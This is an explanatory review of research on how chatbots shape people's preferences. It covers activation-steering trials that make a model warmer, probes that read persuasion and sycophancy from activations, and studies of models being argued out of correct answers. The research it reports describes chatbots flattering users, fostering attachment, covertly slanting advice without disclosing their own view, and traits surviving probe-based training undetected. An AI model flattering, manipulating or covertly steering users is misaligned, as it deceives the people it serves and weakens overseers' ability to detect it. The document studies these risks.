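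With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, considered it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to follow its advice. Personalisation made no clear difference to how close they felt or how useful they found it. It also did not make them accept more bad suggestions in a final test where the chatbot proposed impossible uses for a household object. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove the changes across sessions more than personalisation did.

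Personalisation and repeated exposure had effects of similar size on people's inclination to follow the chatbot's advice, but in opposite directions. That inclination rose by about 0.08 points a session, or 0.32 points between the first day and the fifth. On the first day, it was 0.34 to 0.39 points lower in the personalised groups than in the non-personalised group, whereas people usually fear that personalisation will raise it. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon puts people off. That can't fully explain the result for the group whose chatbot relied on earlier conversations, because on the first day there were none. The model had only its instructions to personalise, and something about the way it followed them must have made its advice less welcome.

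The trial also measured whom people would feel comfortable asking for advice, which is close to a preference. After five days, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot than a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking other people had fallen in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. Participants also found it more acceptable than before to share intimate information with an AI or seek friendship from one.

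*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a month-long study of chatbots that help people judge news stories. Participants' agreement with the AI in conversation rose from about 21% in the first week to 28.5% in the last, while their independent reasoning did not measurably improve. They may have sensibly learned that the chatbot was usually right, but a habit of agreeing with it would make them easier to mislead if it were ever wrong or slanted.

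Neither study shows that growing receptiveness turns into changed opinions. Akbulut and colleagues also randomised personalisation but not exposure. Everyone had five sessions, so the changes from day to day might have come from something else that changed over the week. People may have got used to the questions, found the later topics more engaging, or put more into the conversations as they went on. Separating these from the effect of the chatbot would take a trial that randomly varied how often people talked to it, or that gave some of them no chatbot.

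## Trials that steer the model's internal activations

Researchers can also measure a chatbot's effect over weeks by varying the chatbot itself. In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of one model that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. They controlled this behaviour by changing the model's activations as it generated text.

### How a steering vector works

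To steer a model, researchers choose one of its layers and add a multiple of the steering vector to the activations there:

new activation = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the vector, and λ (lambda) is the dose. A dose of zero leaves the model unchanged, a positive dose strengthens the trait, and a negative dose weakens it. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the direction from the earlier example, and stands for friendliness. The activation (4, −3) has a projection of 0 on that direction, so it contains no friendliness before steering.

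| Dose (λ) | New activation | Projection on the friendliness direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (3.4, −3.8) | −1 |
| 0 | (4, −3) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (4.3, −2.6) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (4.6, −2.2) | 1 |

The model's later layers use the altered activations, so the tone of its replies changes. Researchers can raise friendliness in steps as small as they like, because the steering strength can be any number.

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector instead of subtracting one average activation from another. Three language models wrote thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. A relationship-seeking reply might joke, express feelings, claim to have lived through something or show a personal interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one stays formal and impersonal. "Warm" and "cold" are convenient short names for the two. The training program then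 adjusted v to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ( dβ [ log(P′(warm)/P(warm)) − log(P′(cold)/P(cold)) ] )

P is the probability that the original model gives a reply, and P′ is the probability after adding dv to the activations. The program sets d to +1 or −1 at random. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how far the steered model departs from the original, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If d is +1 and the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the part in square brackets is 1.39. The whole quantity then falls to 0.63, from 0.69 when the vector has no effect. When d is −1, training pushes the probabilities the other way, so subtracting the vector makes the model colder.

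The researchers trained 32 vectors in two sizes of Meta's Llama-3.1 and chose one that changed the model's friendliness a lot with little loss of coherence. They applied it at layer 31 of the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Middle layers worked best, probably because early layers process basic features of the text and late ones come just before the model picks the next word.

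### Steering compared with written instructions

Written instructions would have made it hard to set precise levels of friendliness, since nobody knows in advance whether "very friendly" is twice as far from neutral as "somewhat friendly". And if enough people with a cold chatbot asked it to be friendlier, the groups would become more alike and the trial would underestimate the effect of friendliness.

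Kirk and colleagues first tested the doses in a calibration study, in which 297 participants rated conversations at doses from −1.5 to 1.5 on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. The ratings rose linearly with the dose, and the replies did not become clearly less coherent.

An AI grader, not those 297 people, scored the comparison with written instructions. Each unit of steering raised Llama's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Instructions describing equivalent steps raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. Because the two methods were tested on different models, some of this difference may come from the models rather than the method. The steeper rise also doesn't show that steering gives finer control, since more strongly worded instructions might have produced a steeper rise too.

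The test of whether users could override the model's style is more convincing. Simulated users asked partway through a conversation for a different style, such as talking "like we're close friends". The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for the instructed models. Llama without steering shifted about as easily as the instructed models, so the resistance must have come from the vector. However, this test used doses of 1.5 and −1.5, while the trial used only doses between −1 and 1, where resistance may have been weaker.

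Other research casts doubt on steering as a general replacement for instructions. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of getting two small Google models to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's request and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Instructions scored higher than all the existing steering methods.

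That contest scored each method on its best balance of concept, relevance and fluency at a single strength, whereas a dose-response trial needs a range of strengths that users can't easily undo. How well steering works also depends on the trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for instructions to a small Llama. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for instructions. A vector can apparently bring out a tendency the model already has much better than it can supply knowledge, so steering suits a tendency such as friendliness.

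Steering methods have also improved. The best ones in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) act on every layer, and some also vary their strength from one activation to the next. They outperformed instructions on most of the models tested. But a method that works in one model may fail in another. *As a Language Model* (2026) describes a vector meant to make a model talk as if it had experiences, which worked in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen. Anyone repeating Kirk and colleagues' trial with another model would therefore have to redo the calibration.

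### The vector changes more than friendliness

Ideally, steering would change only one trait. Kirk and colleagues ran 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and safety on the steered model, and most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the original across the range of doses used in the trial. Sycophancy was an exception, rising steadily with the dose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5.

The formula makes such side effects likely. If flattery had the direction (1, 0) in the earlier example, adding the friendliness vector once would raise the projection onto flattery from 4 to 4.6. Adding a vector leaves another trait unchanged only if the two directions are at right angles, and even then later layers may mix them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied a related method that steers single features, which a separate program extracts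 from a model's activations. Steering one feature often disturbed unrelated ones, and the effect of steering could vary with the context.

Some of the trial's apparent effects of friendliness may therefore come from flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, even without four weeks of use. This may not matter much for judging commercial products, since a company that makes its chatbot warmer will probably also make it more sycophantic. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because a developer would want to know whether a warm chatbot that disagreed with people would have the same effects. Researchers could test that by subtracting the flattery part from the vector. In the example, this would leave (0, 0.8), which adds friendliness but no flattery.

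### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults in spring 2025. They talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 400 people received each of the five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about their feelings and personal lives and the other half to debate British policies. They gave half of all participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

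In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot at one of the same five doses, then answered a survey about a month later without talking to it again. The table shows the difference in scale points between people with a warm chatbot (0.5 or 1) and people with a cold one (−0.5 or −1).

| Outcome | Four weeks of use | About a month after one session |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | – |
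| How helpful it was | +0.2 | – |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | – |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | – |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | – |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +1.3 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 | +0.9 |

The figures in the last column are indistinguishable from zero. The main comparison leaves out the dose of zero because people could easily talk an unsteered chatbot into another style. Leaving it out also makes the comparison fairer, because the warm and cold chatbots received disturbances of the same size in opposite directions, while the unsteered chatbot received none. *As a Language Model* found that adding a random vector to Qwen noticeably changed its behaviour, so disturbing a model's activations can have effects unrelated to the trait.

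### Liking it less but wanting it more

In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session. People tired a little of the warm chatbots, but slightly more than half of the narrowing came from other people getting used to the cold ones.

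Sadness about the end of each week's conversations increased by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and slightly faster at higher doses. Kirk and colleagues treat this sadness as a measure of wanting, and argue that liking and wanting diverged, as they can in addiction.

The rise in sadness is difficult to interpret because most of it came in the last week. The question was whether people felt sad that their conversations with the AI "are finished this week", and by then the conversations were ending for good. The study was ending too, and it paid £12 an hour and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed it. These endings may explain much of the upward trend, but they can't easily explain the difference between the warm and cold groups, since they affected everyone. Another question, whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions, comes closer to measuring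 wanting. The researchers combined it with a question about using the AI's information or advice, and the warm chatbots scored only 2.7 points higher on the combined measure.

The researchers also sorted people by whether their own liking and sadness had gone up or down over the month.

| | Sadness at endings rose | Sadness at endings fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

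Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23% who came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder about endings. But they classified people only by the direction of each person's trend, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. They also treated the rise in the final week as a sign of growing attachment.

Most of these people would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold chatbot. The researchers estimate that one additional person shows it for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Combined with their reported odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with a cold one. The researchers tested only for an increase, and an ordinary test for a change in either direction would have put the result right at the usual threshold for significance. The difference was larger, roughly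 27% versus 18%, between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and people who debated policy with a cold one. That comparison is closer to how people use companion apps, but the two groups differed in both the topic and the chatbot's warmth.

Other evidence also suggests caution about the word "dependency". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The review found that these bonds can mean a lot to people, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

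Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test that doesn't rely on self-reported feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye used some of their own time to do it. The 44% who said goodbye had reported far more sadness than the others (65.6 compared with 35.9), which suggests that the sadness ratings measure something real.

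The goodbyes are weaker evidence that friendliness creates attachment. They were most common with the moderately warm chatbot, but many people with the coldest one said goodbye too, so the warm and cold groups as a whole did not clearly differ. Kirk and colleagues also say that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but it was the odds that doubled, which implies an increase from about 28% to 44%. That increase could reflect politeness rather than attachment, because people have less reason to say goodbye to a chatbot they have just met.

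### A changed preference for AI companionship

The trial's best evidence of preference change comes from a question about how likely people were to seek companionship from an AI in future. They answered before the four weeks and again at the end, on a scale from 0 ("I will never do this") to 100 ("I will certainly do this"). After adjustment for their first answers, people who had used a warm chatbot ended up 5.8 points higher than people who had used a cold one, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. Talking about personal matters instead of politics added 7.5 points.

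Among experiments that alter a model's internals, this is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can change what people want. The researchers assigned the dose at random, and it changed what people expected to seek out later. Using the product increased demand for more of it, which is the kind of change theorists warn about. As far as the published methods show, nobody instructed the chatbots to argue for AI companionship. But the researchers asked participants to discuss with the chatbot each week whether they were willing to continue the study. If the warm chatbots were better at encouraging them to continue, some of the effect may have come from ordinary persuasion.

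Access to the model's activations matters less to this conclusion than the phrase "white-box evidence" suggests. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, describes the trial as a causal map from mechanistic changes in AI behaviour to psychological outcomes in people. But the evidence is causal because of random assignment, and a trial that used a sufficiently robust written instruction instead of steering would support the same conclusion. Steering also didn't reveal whether people responded to the jokes, the claims of lived experience or the flattery.

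People also answered the final question at the end of their last session, after a month with the chatbot, so nobody knows whether the 5.8-point effect lasted. It may have faded, since the trial of covert persuasion about social media found that only about a third of its effect remained after eight weeks. People also reported only their intentions, which they may not have acted on. Researchers could have asked them again a month later and checked whether they had started using an AI companion.

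The single-session trial followed up after about a month and found a difference of only 1.3 points between the warm and cold groups. Kirk and colleagues see this as a sign that the effect requires repeated use. The later difference in the belief that AI is conscious was 0.9 points, and they conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole.

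Timing could also explain the difference between the groups, because the daily users answered immediately and the single-session group answered after a month's break. One conversation may have changed people's preferences and beliefs just as much as 20 did, with the effect wearing off before anyone measured it. The effect on the daily users might also have faded after a break. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, although both trials drew on the same pool of volunteers. The companionship result for the single-session group is also imprecise, partly because the researchers hadn't asked that group the question beforehand, and it is compatible with a lasting effect of about 3 points.

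A trial would need four randomly assigned groups to separate the effects of repetition from those of recency. Two groups would have a single conversation, and two would have conversations over a month. In each pair, one group would answer immediately after its last conversation and the other would answer a month later.

### Why the strongest dose didn't have the strongest effect

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness (0.5) and were lower at the strongest dose (1). Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that makes many claims about its feelings and past experiences may put people off in a similar way. Incoherent replies are a less likely explanation, because the calibration study found no clear loss of coherence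 at higher doses.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where commercial products fall on this curve. Scores for relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on the ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, which the researchers describe as close to the dose with the greatest effect.

However, the location of the peak is quite uncertain. The trial tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the peak could be well to either side of 0.5. The researchers fitted a curve with four adjustable terms to results at five doses, and such a curve can fit almost any pattern. The comparison with commercial models also depends on an AI grader's scores meaning the same thing for a steered Llama as for a newer and more capable chatbot. A rise followed by a fall is well supported, but the claim that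 today's products are near the most habit-forming dose is not.

The shape of the curve still matters to developers, because a company that adjusted its chatbot's friendliness to maximise people's ratings would settle on a moderate level, which is also where the trial found the strongest attachment. The warm chatbots' shrinking advantage also supports the earlier point that short-term ratings overestimate long-term liking.

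### No gain in wellbeing

Whether a greater desire for friendlier chatbots is harmful may depend on whether they make people happier. People's mood after each conversation was 2.5 points better with the warm chatbots than with the cold ones, though this benefit shrank over the month. It did not carry over into emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, on which the two groups differed by 0.00 SD at the end, with a margin of error of 0.05. Loneliness and social connection didn't clearly differ either.

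These results are precise, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so they don't show whether people would have been better off without one. People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (by 0.06 SD). Their emotional health was about the same as the single-session group's, while the policy debaters' was better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations with an AI may be a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful. This interpretation depends on comparing two groups that the researchers had not randomised against each other, and it seems odd that arguing about British policy with a chatbot would be good for people.

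Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison for ordinary assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week break slightly reduced loneliness, and participants met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after resuming AI use, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

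Most of these people used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked other people for help instead during the break. If AI use makes people lonelier by replacing such requests, a warm assistant and a cold one could have the same effect, which would fit the lack of any difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But participants in the longer break knew they were giving up AI and may have made a deliberate effort to see people. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness, not preferences, so their trial doesn't show whether a break reduces people's interest in AI companionship.

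### Political and consumer preferences

The preference that changed in Kirk and colleagues' trial was for AI itself. A month with a pleasant chatbot gives people direct experience of AI to judge by. A chatbot has no such advantage in changing how people vote or which pension they buy. The model's size also limits the result. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe it as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of their time. More capable chatbots might hold people's interest for longer, or people might be more used to chatbots by now.

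The trial also collected data on persuasion. In the policy debates, the chatbot argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support before and after. Once a week, they discussed a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. These results could show whether a friendlier chatbot is better at changing people's minds about other things, and whether any advantage grows as people get to know it. Kirk and colleagues left this analysis for a separate paper, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

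No published trial appears to have steered a model's activations to test whether this changes people's political or consumer preferences. Velez and colleagues gave their covert chatbot written instructions, and so did Hackenburg and colleagues in their experiments on petitions. Some related work stops short of the question:

- In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated the emotion and clarity of steered text. Clarity varied a lot with the strength of steering, which is why a trial needs to calibrate its doses first.
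- *Emergent Persuasion* steers models towards certain personality traits to find out whether they begin persuading without instructions, but studies the models' behaviour and not its effect on people.
- *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) applies steering to simulated respondents.
- *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment that showed 246 people a display of a model's activations, without using them to steer it.

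A steering trial could test whether people's political views begin to shift before or after they notice a model's bias. Velez and colleagues' experiment left this open because it tested only one set of covert instructions, which had little effect on attitudes but still made the service seem slightly more biased. With a vector for political slant, researchers could increase the steering strength in small steps and measure both attitudes and perceived bias at each step. The result would also matter for detecting such influence, because a company that steered its model would have no hidden instruction for a user to extract or an employee to leak, although auditors could still look for a slant in the replies.

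Steering might be a poor tool for this purpose. Much of chatbots' persuasive power seems to come from the number of facts they supply, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that vectors are poor at adding knowledge the model isn't already using in the conversation. A vector might therefore change how warmly a chatbot speaks of a candidate without improving its arguments. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a written instruction to supply the arguments and a vector to vary the friendliness. Kirk and colleagues' policy debates already had this form, with a chatbot arguing for the same proposals at five levels of warmth.

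## Reading persuasion from a model's internal activations

Kirk and colleagues changed a chatbot's activations to see how people would respond. Other researchers only read the activations, looking for signs that someone is persuading, flattering or giving in. If these signs are reliable, a company could check millions of conversations cheaply, and an auditor could examine an open model's activations for a slant that isn't obvious from its replies.

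### How a probe scores a conversation

The usual probe calculates

softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token. W has a row of weights for each label, and b adds a fixed amount to each label's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b until the probabilities match labelled examples, and leaves the language model unchanged.

Suppose the label "persuaded" has weights (0.2, 0.3) and a fixed amount of 0, while "not persuaded" has weights (0.1, −0.1) and a fixed amount of 0.4. If the activation after one turn is (3, 4), the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, which gives an 82% probability of "persuaded". If the next turn changes the activation to (4, −3), the scores become −0.1 and 1.1, and the probability falls to 23%. Repeating this after every turn, with the conversation so far as the input, gives a curve that may show where an attempt at persuasion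 succeeded or failed.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes to detect whether the persuasion worked, which appeal the persuader was using (logic, emotion or credibility), and the listener's personality. GPT-4o wrote about 100 example conversations for each label, and the researchers took the activations from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. They tested the probes on conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity, and on synthetic conversations between AI agents.

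The outcome probe separated successes from failures best around turns 8 to 12 of the human conversations, which had about 20 turns, and in the last turn or two of the synthetic ones, which had about 10. Listeners usually said whether they agreed at these points, so the probe's performance shows when the outcome became clear in the text, which may not be when anyone changed their mind. A donor may have decided several turns before saying so, or may have said yes to end the conversation.

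The probe also made mistakes. In one conversation, its estimate dropped sharply when the listener refused to donate, then rose again when the two people said goodbye with phrases like "Have a nice day!" In another, the agreeableness probe scored a clarifying question as resistance. Low agreeableness or high neuroticism scores in turns 3 to 5 identified many of the people who would refuse, but those scores may have reflected early signs of refusal rather than personality. In the researchers' own example of a high neuroticism score, the listener was already refusing in those turns.

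Some of the test data is weak too. Most of the original conversations ended in success, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 generate more unsuccessful ones. The probe could therefore have scored well on the "human" conversations partly by recognising GPT-4.1's style. For persuasion strategies, GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly better than chance (0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore scored the strategy probe by how closely it matched another GPT model, but a close match doesn't show that either was right.

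The most important limitation is that Llama only processed transcripts of other speakers' conversations. Its activations can show how a model represents persuasion in a transcript, but not whether a chatbot is trying to persuade its own user. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect probes to be most useful on a model doing the persuading, but they didn't test this.

### How much the words give away

Asking Llama whether the listener had been persuaded gave nearly the same peak accuracy as the probe, at about the same turns in the conversation. The probe's clearest advantage was speed, assuming the activations were already stored. It is therefore unclear whether a probe finds anything that the words alone would not reveal.

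Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, which is the score that a classifier gets from simple features of the text, such as which words appear. The useful figure is the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves:

(probe score − floor) / (highest possible score − floor)

A probe that scores 0.95 out of 1 achieves 90% of the possible improvement over a floor of 0.5, but only half of the possible improvement over a floor of 0.9.

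In 2024, Yida Chen and others published a well-known set of probes that identified a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a Llama model's activations, with scores between 0.94 and 0.98. Garg found that a text-only classifier scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on the same conversations, because language models had written those conversations to reveal the four attributes. We therefore can't tell from the probes' high scores whether the model has an internal picture of the user.

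Probes for truth have passed this test. Researchers trained them on comparisons of numbers and tested them on translations from Spanish, where they scored 0.97 and a text-only classifier was at chance. Researchers could run a similar test for persuasion by training a probe on charity appeals and trying it on arguments about tax, where words like "donate" would no longer help.

### A model's picture of its user

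A chatbot can tailor its arguments to someone without a profile, because people reveal a lot about themselves as they talk. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what models infer by asking them multiple-choice questions about the user after a conversation. The questions covered 13 attributes, such as gender, education and trust in AI. The researchers compressed the activations from the conversation into 128 numbers and added these to a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. Training adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first.

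The researchers compared this method with ordinary probes trained on messages that stated or hinted at the user's attributes. On a measure where 1 is perfect, those probes scored 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations with Llama. The new method scored about 0.7 on both. For the natural conversations, an answer counted as correct if it matched the model's own answer about the user, so a probe could score perfectly even if the model was wrong about the user.

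Holmov and colleagues also edited the 128 numbers to change what the model inferred about the user. In Llama, this produced the intended answer about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change of the same size. In one example, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low led the model to suggest cheaper travel. But the edits also changed 37% of answers about other attributes.

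A model may also infer what a person is seeking from a conversation. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had language models score messages for how much the writer seemed to want validation, emotional support or information. They then trained probes to predict those scores from the activations of two Llama models. Steering the models away from the probe directions for validation and emotional support made replies less validating, with little loss of quality as judged by a separate program.

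Steering a model as if the user wanted objectivity unexpectedly made its replies more evasive. The direction used for steering may therefore represent something other than its label, such as a cautious style of writing. Cheng and colleagues say their results don't establish that a single internal state corresponds to an assumption about the user.

Their survey suggests that such assumptions about people can be wrong. For posts about personal conflicts, participants expected emotional support or reassurance 68% of the time when the writer was asking other people, but 54% when they imagined asking an AI. A model that learned from human conversations may therefore comfort someone who wanted an assessment.

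### Directions for flattery and other traits

In 2025, Runjin Chen and others described a way to find "persona vectors", which are directions for traits such as sycophancy. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used a similar method to find a direction for altruism in a small Qwen model:

1. Claude wrote 50 moral dilemmas.
2. Qwen answered each one under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it.
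3. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
4. They averaged the activations across each answer, then averaged the differences between the paired answers.

Qwen's activations lay further along this direction when its instructions encouraged altruism, so the direction can serve as a monitor. Steering raised the amount that Qwen gave a stranger from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. A vector for forgiveness was less successful. In a game about trusting someone after a broken promise or other betrayal, stronger steering made Qwen's replies sound more forgiving but made its choices less forgiving. It sent small amounts and described this as a careful way to rebuild confidence, so a monitor for forgiving language would have missed the change in behaviour.

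For sycophancy, the paired answers usually differ in whether they agree with the user's stated opinion. Several checks help to show whether the resulting direction is real:

- **Different data.** *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) derived one direction from 450 pairs and another from a separate dataset. Their cosine similarity was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 that they are at right angles.
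- **Random directions.** Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, compared steering with random pushes of the same size. Random pushes barely affected sycophancy in Gemma but reduced it in Qwen, so part of the apparent effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model at all.
- **New questions.** Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicted when a model would abandon a correct answer after a user objected. In a pilot, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to find it, where 0.5 is guessing, but 0.53 on questions held back from that process. With more data, the best scores on held-back questions were 0.58 and 0.55.

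The failure on new questions shows the risk of using a small dataset. The pilot had 52 examples, each with 1,536 numbers, and with so many numbers per example, a direction can separate almost any two groups by chance. The same method perfectly detected whether a user had objected at all, so it could find a strong signal when there was one.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, got much better results on a similar task, with scores above 0.9. They used larger models, but timing probably matters as well, because detecting flattery that a model has already written is much easier than predicting it. They took the activations after the model had finished its reply, when the text already showed whether the model had given in, while Aamir and Bin Adil took them before the reply began.

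Even a good detector can raise many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 conversations contains harmful flattery, and a probe catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495.

Sycophancy may not have a single direction in a model's activations, either. Baez and colleagues separated sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. A probe trained on the factual kind scored 0.91 on opinions in Gemma but only 0.61 in Llama. Steering Llama with separate vectors reduced its agreement with users' opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined vector. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also found separate representations for undeserved agreement, deserved agreement and praise, so a model could still praise bad work after a developer stops it from endorsing false claims.

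Different directions can also have similar effects. Kelkar and colleagues found that vectors for playing a sceptic, a judge or a devil's advocate reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. These vectors were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built one. Reducing sycophancy with a vector therefore doesn't prove that the vector is the model's own representation of sycophancy.

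Developers can use such directions in training as well as for monitoring. But a model trained against a probe may keep the trait in a form that the probe no longer detects. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalised models during training for relying on a sycophancy direction when preferring one reply to another. This reduced sycophancy in models of several sizes, and a newly trained probe could still detect the concept afterwards. A developer who trains this way would need to retrain and retest its probes.

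### Information that a model has but may not use

A model can represent internally that a user is wrong without this affecting its reply. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) test this distinction unusually clearly in *Advising or Convincing?*. They first made six models choose a side on 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. In separate conversations, they asked each model to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way.

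All six models could argue for either side with almost no trace of their own choice. When they helped a user think through a question, they gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies if that position differed from the model's choice, and in 16% if it matched. Of the critical replies, 85% did not mention that the model had a view. Other language models labelled the replies, and there were no human labels to check theirs against.

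One of the models, Ministral, followed users' political leanings almost perfectly. A probe still identified which side Ministral itself had chosen 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53%. The wording of the questions might explain some of this accuracy, since a classifier given only the text could learn that a model tends to choose, for example, the more liberal option.

Steering provides stronger evidence. The researchers found the direction that separated requests the model agreed with from requests it disagreed with, then pushed the activations against the model's own side. Qwen's replies to users who wanted help moved from 1.29 to −1.76 on a scale from −4 to 4, where positive numbers favour the model's own side. Random pushes of the same size did not have this effect. The same steering changed almost nothing when the researchers asked the models to argue for a given side. Information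 about the model's agreement was present in both tasks, but it seemed to influence only the replies to users who wanted help.

However, steering barely affected one of the three models, and at full strength it garbled about half of Ministral's replies. At half strength, most of Ministral's replies were readable and the effect went the same way. Deleting the direction left the replies unchanged. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the model stores the information in more than one place. The result also means that the direction can influence advice without the model normally depending on it.

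They warn that regular users may gradually drift towards their assistant's positions, but this is a hypothesis, since no users took part in the study. A small effect is plausible, because advice that people ask for is closer to the slanted discussions of social media in Velez and colleagues' trial, which did shift attitudes, than to the brief asides about a basic income.

### How a model is talked out of a correct answer

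The most detailed account of persuasion inside a model concerns a model that is itself the target. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then added a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They traced what happened through attention heads, which are the parts of each layer that bring information from one token to another:

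1. Attention heads in earlier layers pick up key words from the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer.
2. These heads change how strongly each answer option is marked along a single direction in the activations.
3. A few heads in the middle layers turn their attention to the option with the strongest mark.
4. Those heads copy that option forward, and the model gives it as the answer.

To find the heads that mattered, the researchers ran each question with and without the passage. In the run with the passage, they then replaced the output of one part of the model with that part's output from the other run. For most parts, this made little difference. In Llama-3, replacing the output of a single head raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average. Replacing only that head's attention pattern raised it by 42 points, so the passage worked mainly by redirecting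 attention. Changing an option's mark directly also changed the answer, and disguising the key words weakened the effect.

The same pattern appeared in four families of models. A small correction to the heads raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and left about 95% of answers to ordinary questions unchanged. Sun and colleagues tested only multiple-choice tasks, so a model writing freely may be persuaded through a different mechanism.

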